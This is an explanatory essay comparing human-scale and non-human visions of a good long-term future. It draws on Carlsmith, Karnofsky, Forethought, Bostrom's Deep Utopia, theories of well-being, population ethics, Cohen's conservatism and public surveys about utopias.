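# Human and non-human utopias: what different visions of a good long-term future involve

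## What the two kinds of utopia are

Philosophers who write about the long-term future tend to use "utopia" loosely, to mean a future that goes extremely well rather than the perfect society, planned in advance, that the word often brings to mind. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Actually possible*, uses it for any profoundly good future that humanity and its descendants could actually build, and he expects such a future to have frictions and limits of its own. People who hope for a utopia in this sense disagree most about whether its inhabitants would still live anything like a human life.

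In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live wherever they like, on Earth or elsewhere. They choose their own communities and customs, and they settle conflicts by bargaining instead of fighting. Much of the Earth has returned to wilderness. A visitor from the present would understand most of what happened there.

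In *Letter from Utopia*, by contrast, Nick Bostrom (2008) imagines a future being writing to present-day humans to explain what its life is like, though it admits that it mostly cannot. It has read all their libraries in an instant. It has also experienced human life in slums, palaces and sweatshops, and has ideas that only such wide experience makes possible. It says that the best moment of a human life is no closer to what it has than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Bodies in its world may or may not be made of flesh, with a trunk, head, arms and legs.

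The society of a hundred billion is a human-scale utopia, a very good future whose inhabitants live lives that people today would recognise as human. The letter-writer belongs to a non-human utopia, a very good future whose main inhabitants are vastly enhanced, artificial or otherwise unlike present humans. "Scale" here refers to the kind of lives people live, so a human-scale utopia could still fill a galaxy.

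### Concrete and sublime visions

Carlsmith sorts utopias by how people describe them. Concrete utopias are described in specific, usually human-sized terms, and include most utopias in literature. Another example is his friend's hope, perhaps a joke, to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. George Orwell complained that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. Such utopias can seem dull, but Carlsmith has a different concern. He thinks that whether people today can imagine a perfect society is very weak evidence about how good a society could be.

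Carlsmith worries that concrete utopias are too small and too familiar. Novelists tend to keep human beings as they are and change the property laws or sexual customs. Private daydreams tend to keep the dreamer's present life, remove the problems and add a favourite style of decoration. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Bostrom, who warned against deciding now what would be best for a civilisation that might have brains the size of planets. If the great apes had debated whether to evolve into humans, they might have listed a large supply of bananas among the advantages. They would have been right, but they would have missed nearly everything else that becoming human involved.

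The comparison matters only if minds can change a great deal and if it would be good for them to do so. Carlsmith grants that concrete visions would have a better chance of coming close to the truth if human biology and cognition stayed as they are. To show that minds could change, he points to the brain, which has some 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends its signals at hundreds of metres per second at most. None of these figures is near a physical limit, and fairly small differences in brains separate mice from monkeys and monkeys from humans. This is a good reason to expect that much more capable minds are possible but, as Carlsmith recognises, a weaker reason to expect that their lives would be better by any standard that humans care about. He thinks that if his hopes turn out to be false, the most likely reason is that human values are small, and that people cannot care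 about goods so much deeper than the ones they know.

Sublime utopias avoid the apes' mistake, because those who describe them present the future as largely beyond present understanding. But the descriptions may end up with no content. Carlsmith compares two accounts of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and families meet again. In the other, the soul enjoys an eternal union with God that no finite mind can grasp. People can object to the hymns, but they would find it hard to object to the union or to look forward to it.

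Carlsmith's remedy is to start from the best moments of actual lives. In such moments, people often discover that life can be better in some respect than they had known. Carlsmith takes this as evidence of a direction in which life can improve, and supposes that minds built differently could go much further in that direction. His favourite example of the method is Bostrom's letter, which begins by asking readers to recall a moment of bliss. Carlsmith also expects that anyone who really experienced such a future would recognise in it what had first moved them, however strange the rest might be.

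Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. The best moments show that life can be that good for a while, but not that it could stay that good. Bostrom's own letter-writer concedes that humans "are not built for lasting bliss" and feel some relief when normal life returns. The claim that life could keep improving in the same direction, far beyond anything humans have felt, is an extrapolation. Carlsmith is confident of it but does not call it strictly proven. Nobody can test the promise of recognition before reaching utopia.

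Others see more merit in leaving the good society undescribed. In *Picture Imperfect*, the historian Russell Jacoby prefers "iconoclastic" utopians, who refused to spell it out, to those who drew up blueprints. He traces the iconoclastic line back to the biblical ban on graven images. The German philosopher Ernst Bloch used "concrete utopia" in a quite different sense from Carlsmith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch* entry, he meant a hope grounded in real tendencies of the present.

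The distinction between concrete and sublime utopias overlaps with the one between human-scale and non-human utopias, but they are not the same. Holden Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* describes a spectrum of utopias, from today's world without its plainly bad parts to a world in which everyone feels maximum pleasure at all times. The pleasure world can be described in one line, even though it is about as far from human life as a future could be.

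### Three questions in one

"Human or non-human?" also combines several questions that have separate answers: how familiar daily life is, what kind of mind lives it, and how large the civilisation is.

A digital person would have a different kind of mind from a biological human but could live the same kind of life. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* describes how "uploading" might produce one. Technicians scan a particular brain in fine detail. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer runs the result. If the procedure works, the resulting mind has the original's memory and personality, and could inhabit a robot body or live in virtual reality. It could live in a simulated village, keep hens and argue with the neighbours. One of Karnofsky's utopias, which relies on what digital people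 could do, lets every citizen choose between doors into different worlds, one of which is today's world without things like disease, hunger and violence.

Bostrom's term "posthuman condition" is broad enough to include many of these futures. In *The Future of Humanity*, a society needs only one of several features to qualify, and it can do so without changing human nature. He thinks a world of uploads would almost certainly qualify, for instance because of its population, life expectancy or control over what its members see and hear. A simulated village could therefore be part of a posthuman condition even if its inhabitants still thought and felt as villagers always have.

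The number of future lives depends on how far a civilisation spreads as well as on whether its members are biological or digital. Toby Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* estimates this number for civilisations of different extents and considers digital persons separately. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use his figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). The estimates are about 10¹⁴ lives (a hundred trillion) if humanity stays biological and on Earth, about 10¹⁸ with digital life on Earth, and about 10²⁷ if biological humanity spreads through the Solar System. On these figures, biological humans who settled the Solar System would outnumber digital minds that never left Earth by a billion to one.

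The questions are still linked in practice. Digital life raises the total at every extent Newberry considers, and for the Milky Way it raises it a billionfold, from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵. According to Greaves and MacAskill, this is because digital beings would survive long voyages more easily, could live in more kinds of place and could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. All these numbers are rough, but they differ so much that even large errors would not change their order.

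Here is where six visions fall on the three questions.

| Vision | Daily life | Kind of mind | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's common-sense utopia | Familiar, with abundance and freedom | Mostly human | A hundred billion people at any time |
| Human villages across the Milky Way | Familiar | Human | Up to about 10²⁵ lives per century |
| A digital person in an ordinary village | Familiar | Human mind running on a computer | One village or billions |
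| The world of Bostrom's letter-writer | Largely beyond present understanding | Vastly enhanced humans and artificial persons | Unspecified |
| A few planet-sized brains | Largely beyond present understanding | Enhanced or artificial | Few inhabitants, enormous resources |
| Hedonium (matter arranged for the most pleasure per unit of resources) | Nothing but pleasure | Whatever feels pleasure most efficiently | A single machine or a galaxy of them |

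The digital villager fits both definitions given earlier, because her life is recognisably human and her mind is artificial. The labels therefore overlap, but her case helps to show what people are objecting to. Someone who fears the loss of friendship and family is objecting to a kind of daily life, and may have no objection to the digital village. The objection is to the kind of mind if they doubt that software can feel anything, in which case they will think nobody in the village has feelings. The planet-sized brains show that "large" is ambiguous, because a civilisation can use a great deal of matter and still have very few members.

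### What makes a life good, and what makes a future good

Whether any of these futures would be good depends partly on what is good for the beings in them. Philosophers call this well-being, meaning whatever is good for someone in itself rather than as a means to something else. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the standard division of theories into three families, which Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a broader classification. A novelist can serve as the example for each of the three families.

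- Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Writing the novel is good for her if she enjoys it, or if it brings her enjoyment later.
- Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. If she wants to finish the book and does, her life goes better to that extent, even if finishing it leaves her flat.
- Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people in their own right. Having written a fine novel is good for her even if she took little pleasure in it and would rather have been a dentist.

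These theories seldom conflict in everyday decisions. Money, health and education help people according to all of them, and people tend to want and enjoy what is on the usual objective lists. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this agreement as an accident of present circumstances. A civilisation able to design minds could fill the future with what they call "happiness machines", blissful beings without real autonomy or growth. A hedonist could consider that future a great success, while an objective list theorist might think it lacked almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future rich in friendship, striving and art might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. Desire theorists face a different puzzle, since a designer could make beings who get everything they want but feel very little.

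In a thought experiment by Crisp, a soul waiting to be born can choose either eighty years of fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure and lives for as long as the soul likes. Simple hedonism, which measures pleasure only by its intensity and duration, as Jeremy Bentham did, implies that a long enough oyster life is the better choice. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Crisp does not think this settles the matter, because some hedonists are ready to accept the oyster. John Stuart Mill tried to keep hedonism and avoid the oyster by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, but critics have long replied that this means valuing something besides pleasure.

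Most philosophers assume that one theory of well-being applies to every creature whose life can go well or badly, including other animals and perhaps AI. Others think humans and non-humans may need different theories. If they are right, ranking a human-scale future against a non-human one is much harder, because there may be no common measure for the two.

A theory of well-being covers one life at a time, but a future contains many, so comparing futures also takes population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its simplest theory is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* writes total well-being as N × Q, the number of individuals multiplied by their average well-being. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people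 at level 5 both come to 1,000, so they are equally good. On this view, adding a happy person improves the world, other things being equal, even if nobody already alive benefits.

The total view also implies that for any excellent world there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living, if enough people live there. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion, and it is the best-known objection to the view. Defenders reply that people have poor intuitions about very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is by definition still good to have.

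The rival theories rank the two small worlds differently. On the average view only Q matters, so the world with 100 people at level 10 is clearly better. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some positive threshold. With the threshold at 5, the smaller world scores 100 × (10 − 5) = 500 and the larger one scores zero. People who hold person-affecting views deny that the well-being of possible people is any reason to create them, so they don't value a civilisation's size in itself. Each of these positions has unwelcome results too. The average view, for example, implies that adding a few tormented lives can be better than adding many pleasant ones, if the pleasant ones would lower the average more. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population can satisfy every principle that people find intuitively compelling, and a growing number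 of them accept the repugnant conclusion and keep the total view.

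## Human lives with abundance and freedom

Forethought's common-sense utopia improves nearly all the conditions of human life without requiring people themselves to change. Its hundred billion people, about twelve times the present population, live in peace, choose their own communities, and are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science and technology keep advancing, with plenty left to discover, but the advances no longer put the world at risk.

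The description rules out only "unnecessary" suffering, which presumably leaves room for the grief and frustration that come with love and ambition. It also includes an unspoiled Earth and very little suffering among animals. These two goals may conflict, because wild animals starve, fall ill and eat one another, and people could spare them only by managing nature closely. Non-biological beings hardly suffer either, so artificial minds may well live in this world. The description doesn't specify how many there are or whether they have any say in how the world is run.

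Forethought uses the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and individual freedom are enough for a mostly great future. The view is intuitively appealing. Forethought's companion article *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) offers a choice between a guaranteed world of abundance and freedom and a gamble with a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. The writers' own intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, but they argue that this intuition is mistaken.

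### From a world without cancer to a world of games

Karnofsky instead builds a human-scale utopia by starting with the present world and taking things away. His most conservative version is identical to today's world except that cancer does not exist. People still die, suffer and struggle. He then suggests removing other diseases, hunger, racism, sexism and nonconsensual violence, which would still allow martial arts. Hardly anyone would resist these improvements, whereas a proposal to end inequality or sadness would make at least some people uneasy.

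People would disagree about what belongs on the list, though. Forethought describes what people with different moral outlooks regard as catastrophes already under way: the loss of faith for many religious people, the fall in marriage and birth rates for moral conservatives, the destruction of species for environmentalists, and extreme inequality for socialists. Removing everything Karnofsky suggests would still leave factory farming, which gives tens of billions of animals a year a miserable life. "The status quo minus clearly bad things" therefore describes many possible worlds, and some people would still see a moral disaster in most of them.

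In Karnofsky's next world, nobody needs to earn a living. Everyone has food, medical care and good health unconditionally, and nobody can physically force anyone else to do anything, except to keep them out of a private space. People spend their time making and enjoying art, games and science far more ambitious than today's. One artwork is a simulation that takes its audience through the first fifty years of a fictional person's life in the twentieth century. The person falls in love at about 25, marries, and divorces painfully at about 50. Soon afterwards they wander into a bar where a band is playing a song that fits the moment perfectly, and the simulation ends. Critics review the whole simulation as a "song". A similar work that builds up to a perfectly timed meal counts as a "sandwich". Players can also fight in a completely realistic war, and those who die in it simply leave the game.

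Much of ordinary life survives in this world. People own property, and some are richer than others, but everyone has enough to live comfortably. They fall in love, raise families and practise religions. They also compete for fans, envy one another, form cliques and make fun of other people's taste, and many fail at what they most wanted to do. They no longer depend on an employer or a government for their comfort and health, but they have also lost the work of saving others from hunger or disease. Karnofsky replies that few people do such work today, and that those who do seem no happier or more fulfilled. His reply addresses concerns about happiness reasonably well, but is less convincing about purpose.

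The songs also make this world less familiar than it first appears. Someone who had heard ten of them would have lived through five hundred years of other people's lives. Their experiences would still be human ones, but no one today has had a life like that.

One step further along the spectrum, nearly everyone has used meditation and similar practices to become much calmer. They have the same careers and games, but they suffer less when they fail and feel less jealousy. Karnofsky admits that this version sounds a little duller and stranger than the one before, even though its inhabitants are better off in an obvious way. The spectrum ends with the world of constant maximum pleasure, which keeps nothing of the present. He does not expect any single point to satisfy most readers, but he hopes each reader will find one between the extremes that satisfies them.

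### Humans beside greater minds

The best-known literary example of abundance and freedom is the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Its human citizens use no money and have almost no laws. They live for centuries, can change sex, and can release drugs into their blood from their own glands. They still throw parties, fall in love, take up hobbies and sulk, and readers can easily understand them.

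The Culture's humans share it with artificial intelligences called Minds, which run its starships and enormous ring-shaped habitats and are far more intelligent than any human. The humans greatly outnumber the Minds, but the Minds do most of the work that keeps the civilisation going. Whether the Culture is a human-scale utopia therefore depends on whom one counts as its main inhabitants. It shows how a recognisably human life could go on alongside much greater beings, though the humans' comfort depends on the goodwill of Minds they could not overrule.

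Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, names the Culture and *Star Trek* as probably the most successful utopian visions today, but points out that most of their action comes from contact with hostile civilisations that are nothing like utopias. In *The Player of Games* (1988), for example, one of the Culture's finest game players is bored at home, and the main plot begins when he travels to a cruel empire where people win high office by playing a game.

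### Improving the world one step at a time

Karnofsky expects people to improve the world slowly, through many separate decisions, rather than by designing a utopia and then building it. If all goes well, he expects the result to be far better than any utopia people can now imagine. He starts from the premise that people judge distant worlds poorly. Someone from three hundred years ago would find many things about the present horrifying, but might feel all right about them after living through the changes one at a time.

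Small changes also let some people try something while others hold back, and a change that sounds terrible when imposed on everyone may be welcome when it is optional. Karnofsky imagines a time when great emotional calm becomes easy to attain. Many people choose it, but a feeling spreads that it is making the world much less interesting, and part of humanity decides against it. He sees something similar in the recent history of sex. In Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, the state has abolished monogamy and everyone treats sex casually. Many people today are almost as casual about sex as Huxley's characters, but those who prefer monogamy generally face no pressure to give it up.

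This is a good argument for a human-scale utopia as the next stage, but less clearly one for staying there. A long enough series of small steps could lead to minds quite unlike present ones, even if each generation was content with its own step. The people judging the last step would have values shaped by the earlier ones. Someone who wants human life to continue would need to give a further reason for stopping.

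Step-by-step improvement also depends on people being able to undo their mistakes. Forethought gives the example of sharing out resources in space first come, first served, which might be impossible to reverse. The first settlers could end up claiming essentially all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. A tiny number of owners might then control most of the future, and later generations would have little to experiment with.

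### Keeping what already exists

Another reason to keep human life much as it is would apply even if everyone knew the alternative was better. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when more valuable ones could replace them. G. A. Cohen was a left-wing political philosopher, and his conservatism is about value rather than party politics. We can set out his argument in four steps, using the account in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021).

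1. Some existing things are valuable in themselves, whatever their consequences.
2. The right way to value such a thing is to value that particular thing, and not only the amount of value in it.
3. Someone who happily destroys it to make a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for value.
4. People therefore have a reason to keep it, even when they could replace it with something better.

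Cohen adds a separate reason for keeping things to which people have a special relation. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate it with a bride who keeps her wedding dress and would not accept a finer one as a substitute, because she was not married in it. Cohen thinks both reasons apply to human beings, who are valuable and also "are us". He would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, perhaps not even envy, because they are part of the package that people cherish. Pugh and colleagues observe that this defence does not require human nature to be special, since if evolution had produced a different creature, the same defence would apply to its nature.

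Pugh and colleagues test the view on Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved it from a unique piece of material, and could now destroy it and use the material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Everyone agrees the *Eve* would be better. Cohen would still keep the *David*, and many people will agree.

The question is harder to answer when the replacement is much better. Suppose the people of a common-sense utopia could stop having children and leave their planets to new beings whose lives would be a thousand times as good. Cohen holds that justice always outweighs the bias towards existing things. He also allows that a large enough gain can justify replacing a valuable thing, provided that people regret the loss, but he does not say how large the gain must be. If existing things count double, the new beings' lives would still be worth five hundred times as much. The bias would favour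 keeping humanity only if it multiplied the value of existing things more than a thousandfold, and a bias that strong would rule out almost any replacement of anything. Cohen's conservatism can therefore decide between futures of similar value, but supporters of non-human utopias think that the futures they propose would be far better than a human one.

The example also raises a doubt about what people would be conserving. Nobody in it dies early, so humanity ends without the loss of any existing person. Neither future humans nor their replacements exist yet, and Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen's argument protects future humans only if humanity itself counts as an existing thing.

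Nebel accepts Cohen's second step but doubts the third, because someone can care about a thing for its own sake and still accept a replacement. He also gives counterexamples. Nobody has a reason to preserve a beautiful sandcastle for ever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is on offer. If All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen loved, became a Christian rock label with some value of its own, the argument would favour keeping the label over restoring the college. Nebel prefers to limit conservatism to things that can themselves fare well or badly. This strongly supports preserving existing people and animals, but less obviously supports preserving a species or a way of life. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler instead bases the reason to preserve something on people's attachments. On his view, those who value humanity have a reason to preserve it, and they cannot feel the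 same attachment to successors who do not yet exist.

Conservatism most clearly opposes replacement. When Pugh and colleagues change their example so that Michelangelo has enough material for both statues, nobody has to lose the *David*. Similarly, a civilisation that created greater minds but left its human communities alone would not have destroyed what Cohen wanted to keep. His view can also allow changes to human beings. All Souls has kept its character while acquiring plumbing and electricity over the centuries, though a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would damage that character. Pugh and colleagues argue that drugs to prevent ageing would be more like the plumbing, because they would preserve abilities that people already value and now lose.

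### Why good worlds sound bad

Descriptions of a human-scale utopia rarely attract anyone, which is surprising given how much of what people love it would keep. Karnofsky thinks this is because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien.

Utopias sound dull because they leave out conflict. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and they form friendships by facing them together or by joking at someone's expense. George Orwell made a related point in his essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, arguing that the poor Cratchit family's Christmas dinner in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* is a convincing picture of happiness because it comes only once a year. Utopias sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only so many ways of life, and readers imagine everyone living the same way. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily list,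 and sense that something is missing.

*Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, has all of these problems. Its characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and other pastimes. Karnofsky concedes that each sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but he pictures fake smiles and someone half-heartedly playing tennis while wondering what it is all for. The community also raises its children collectively, discourages personal thanks, and has counsellors who supervise behaviour. With these details added, Karnofsky finds, Skinner's utopia sounds almost exactly like the dystopia in Huxley's *Brave New World*. In Huxley's novel, the state breeds and raises all the children, and a boy recalls as "horrible" the nearly four weeks he once had to wait for a girl he wanted. The Savage, an outsider who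 prefers poetry and danger to comfort, claims the right to be unhappy and even to catch typhoid.

Karnofsky replies that utopias are hard to describe well, but that this does not make them bad places to live. He thinks a description of the present could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, even though the present is probably much better than their time.

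Karnofsky is most convincing about homogeneity. Any description short enough to read will leave out most of the lives in a world of a hundred billion people. A new world may also stop seeming strange, as cities and aeroplanes did. But sometimes the dullness comes from the world itself rather than the description. Karnofsky makes his own world of games sound livelier by adding competition, envy and failure. This changes the world as well as the description, which suggests that a world without those things might lack something. The rules about gratitude in *Walden Two* are likewise part of how the community lives, so better writing would not have removed them.

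Writers can avoid these problems by promising freedom without describing daily life, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did with his framework of voluntary communities. But readers then have little to picture, and so little to get excited about.

### What people say they want

Karnofsky also tested how much utopias appeal to other people. He collected descriptions from existing writing, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them online. None averaged 4 or higher on a five-point scale. Single features did much better. "No one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored 4.5 or more.

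Respondents liked the utopia of freedom best among the complete utopias. Its people can buy and sell anything, choose how to spend their days and how to educate their children, and do whatever they like as long as they do not interfere with anyone else. Technology has made everything affordable. This surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left, and his government-centred utopia did very badly.

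The winning text was helped by also stating that everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. A version without the promise of happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, so freedom seems to have had some appeal of its own. The ranking is a weak guide to what humanity wants, because the few hundred respondents came from one side of politics and each idea was tested in only one or two wordings. The high scores for single features should also be discounted somewhat, because respondents could support a goal such as ending hunger without giving anything up. Fathom's *AI Governance*, which reports a survey of Americans about a good future with AI, warns that people agree easily on abstract principles and reveal more when they have to accept trade-offs.

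In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) looked for agreement across countries. They found that most people in their samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured one of four utopias, which they call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. The popularity of the four varied by country. Primitivists and Futurists would presumably disagree about most of the technology in Karnofsky's world of games.

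The prospect of a good future affects how people judge human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Between 78% and 90% of the people in each group shown below ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Only these people were then asked whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction. People have little reason to pick the second step unless they think extinction destroys something beyond the lives of its victims.

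| Share who found the step to extinction worse | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Promise of a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The promised future had no war, crime, depression or sadness, and its people were much happier than people today. It therefore belongs near the conservative end of Karnofsky's spectrum, although it removes sadness, which he expected some people to want to keep. In the experiment, many people placed great value on this future once they were told about it. Schubert and colleagues did not ask whether people would care as much about a future full of artificial minds.

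More recent work suggests that people seldom give this concern priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese participants thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, which is close to the reason Cohen would have given. But when Americans ranked eight social problems, they put extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. As in Karnofsky's survey, they gave familiar problems more weight than the future as a whole.

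*My hobby*, a blog post, describes online polls, begun in 2025, that asked Americans about individual parts of a utopia. Two-thirds of respondents said they would choose to live for ever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% said they would not. Other changes had less support.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work on anything, as much or as little as one likes, and still live well, with robots doing the rest | 51% | 25% |
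| Better thinking abilities for everyone | 42% | 19% |
| Settling space | 37% | 16% |
| Cheap, safe and painless changes to anyone's appearance | 23% | 37% |

The polls had samples of only 200 to 500 people, and the wording strongly affected the results. When magic provided the abundance instead of robots, support for the first proposal fell to 38%, with 34% against. A reader commenting on *My hobby* suggested a plausible reason why eternal youth was popular. That question asked what respondents would choose for themselves, while others asked whether the world would be better if everyone had the option. This fits Karnofsky's observation that changes sound worse when people imagine everybody making them.

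The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a similarly lukewarm response to a life without compulsory work. In the survey it describes, 1,041 people in 64 countries compared two futures in which AI does most tasks. Among respondents, 52% preferred a future where everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions, and 39% preferred one where everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central to life. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and all had reliable internet access, so they do not represent the world's population. Those who preferred jobs mainly cited identity, purpose and the company of other people. Yet only 27% of respondents thought their own job was a good one, though 67% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world.

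## What people would do if no work were needed

Many of the survey respondents who chose a guaranteed job over a guaranteed income did so because work gave them a purpose. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends that concern well beyond the loss of jobs. He illustrates the problem with a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and does not know what to do with it. If people develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and manage it safely and well, human effort might serve no practical purpose, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental".

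In *The path to utopia*, a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg (2024), he says purpose can be thought of as a worthwhile goal that takes effort over some time and draws on a person's abilities. Such goals would be hard to find in a world where it was always easier to ask an AI. He compares the necessities of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape.

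### From abundance to "plastic" utopia

Bostrom approaches this condition in steps, which we can follow through the example of a woman who wants to learn Italian.

- In a post-scarcity utopia she can afford any teacher and a year in Rome. She may still do a little work, and Italian may help her with it.
- In a post-work utopia machines do all the jobs, so nobody will pay her for speaking Italian. She can still learn it to read Dante or talk to her husband's family, and she still has to study the verbs.
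- In a post-instrumental utopia she no longer has to study. Machines interpret perfectly, and if she wants the language in her own head, they can put it there by editing her brain.
- In a "plastic" utopia human nature itself is fully malleable. She could delete her wish to learn Italian, or give herself the satisfaction of having mastered it without knowing a word.

The later steps could be years or millennia away, according to The Independent. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Johnathan Bi, 2025), Bostrom explains why it would be hard to teach someone Italian by editing their brain. A machine would have to read the current state of perhaps trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that add Italian without damaging other knowledge or altering the person's personality, and physically make them. Bostrom thinks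 this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until then reading, thinking and talking remain the best ways to change one's own mind.

Bostrom points out that wanting more keeps people in work only if working gets them more of what they want. If AI does everything better and more cheaply, hardly anyone will hire a human. He expects a few exceptions, such as priests and politicians, where people may insist on a human being. So far, people seem to have kept working because they always want more. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that his successors would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people work perhaps 25% less and have spent most of their new wealth on consumption. Much of that spending is competitive, and economic growth can't satisfy everyone who competes, since two billionaires can't both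 own the world's largest yacht.

In his book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it fairly manageable, according to Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review of the same title. A society could educate people for leisure, including hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* highlights the book's comparison with retired people and children, who don't work either, though nobody takes this as a sign of failure.

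"Deep redundancy" also removes the point of things people do for themselves. The blogger Daniel Smith observes that Bill Gates does not need a job but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would be clean before he noticed, and tiny robots could exercise his muscles while he slept.

Raising a child is a harder case, because someone else's welfare is at stake. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is more responsive than any parent and has just the right flaws. If a child is better off with the nanny, parents who insist on doing the job themselves always do some harm. Bostrom answers, in the interview with Bi, that a parent and child value their connection to each other in particular. A robot that secretly took the parent's place would end that relationship, even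 if the child never noticed. This gives parents a good reason to stay in their children's lives but a weaker one to do everything themselves, since a father could let the nanny change nappies and teach fractions without ending his relationship with his child.

### Five defences, and what mind editing does to them

Bostrom is optimistic about this world, though he does not try to promote it. He first sets aside its most obvious benefit, ending a great deal of human and animal suffering, which he thinks might be reason enough to want it. He then adds positive values one at a time. Pleasure and rich experience would become easier to get if people could edit their minds at will. The other values on his list are less secure, because they depend on people choosing not to make certain edits.

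The first is **pleasure**, which Bostrom suspects may matter more than anything else on the list, though there is little of intellectual interest to say about it. He thinks people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried the kinds that mature technology could offer. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. Editing makes such pleasure possible. But pleasure does not give anyone a purpose, so it can only compensate for the loss of one.

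**The texture of experience** is what the pleasure is about. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, as in some traditional ideas of heaven. Editing people's minds could also give an ordinary reader the judgement of a great critic, or the ability to appreciate art far beyond anything humans can now follow. Bostrom is unsure whether worthwhile art would eventually run out. If it did, he suggests, people could adjust their standards of what is interesting and draw ever finer distinctions. That seems to weaken this defence, because once people can set their own standard of interest, their fascination with something is no longer evidence that it deserves their attention.

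**Activities done for their own sake** could still fill people's time. Alexander pictures a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with Jane Austen. Nobody thinks his life is fake, and he can enjoy the same pleasures again and again. Bostrom remarks that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. But in a plastic world, the aristocrat could have the feeling of the walk without taking it. He would then have a reason to go out only if he valued walking the dog itself, not just how it feels.

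**Artificial purpose** adds a goal. Golfers decide to get a ball into eighteen holes using only clubs, although it would be easier to carry it. The woman learning Italian could decide to learn by study alone, but she would have to make the ban on shortcuts part of her goal, as golfers do. Mind editing would make the ban harder to keep, because whenever she struggled with the subjunctive, she could install knowledge of it or delete her wish to continue. Climbers already ignore a milder version of this temptation, since a helicopter could take some of them to the top.

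Alexander raises a different problem. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter could lift in two years' time, so the competition would hold little excitement. If the competitors had robot bodies, the best-built body would win. The organisers would have to decide what counted as an unfair advantage when competitors could choose all their abilities. His point applies less to the Italian student, who has no rivals and may not mind knowing how well she will do.

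**Social and cultural entanglement** is meant to provide purposes that people have not made up for themselves. In Bostrom's simplest case, someone wants a friend to do something in person, and if the friend cares about them, she has to do it herself. Greenberg gives the everyday example of a wedding speech, which would disappoint the couple if an AI had written it, however good it was. Traditions can work the same way, because a festival performed entirely by robots might not count as continuing the tradition.

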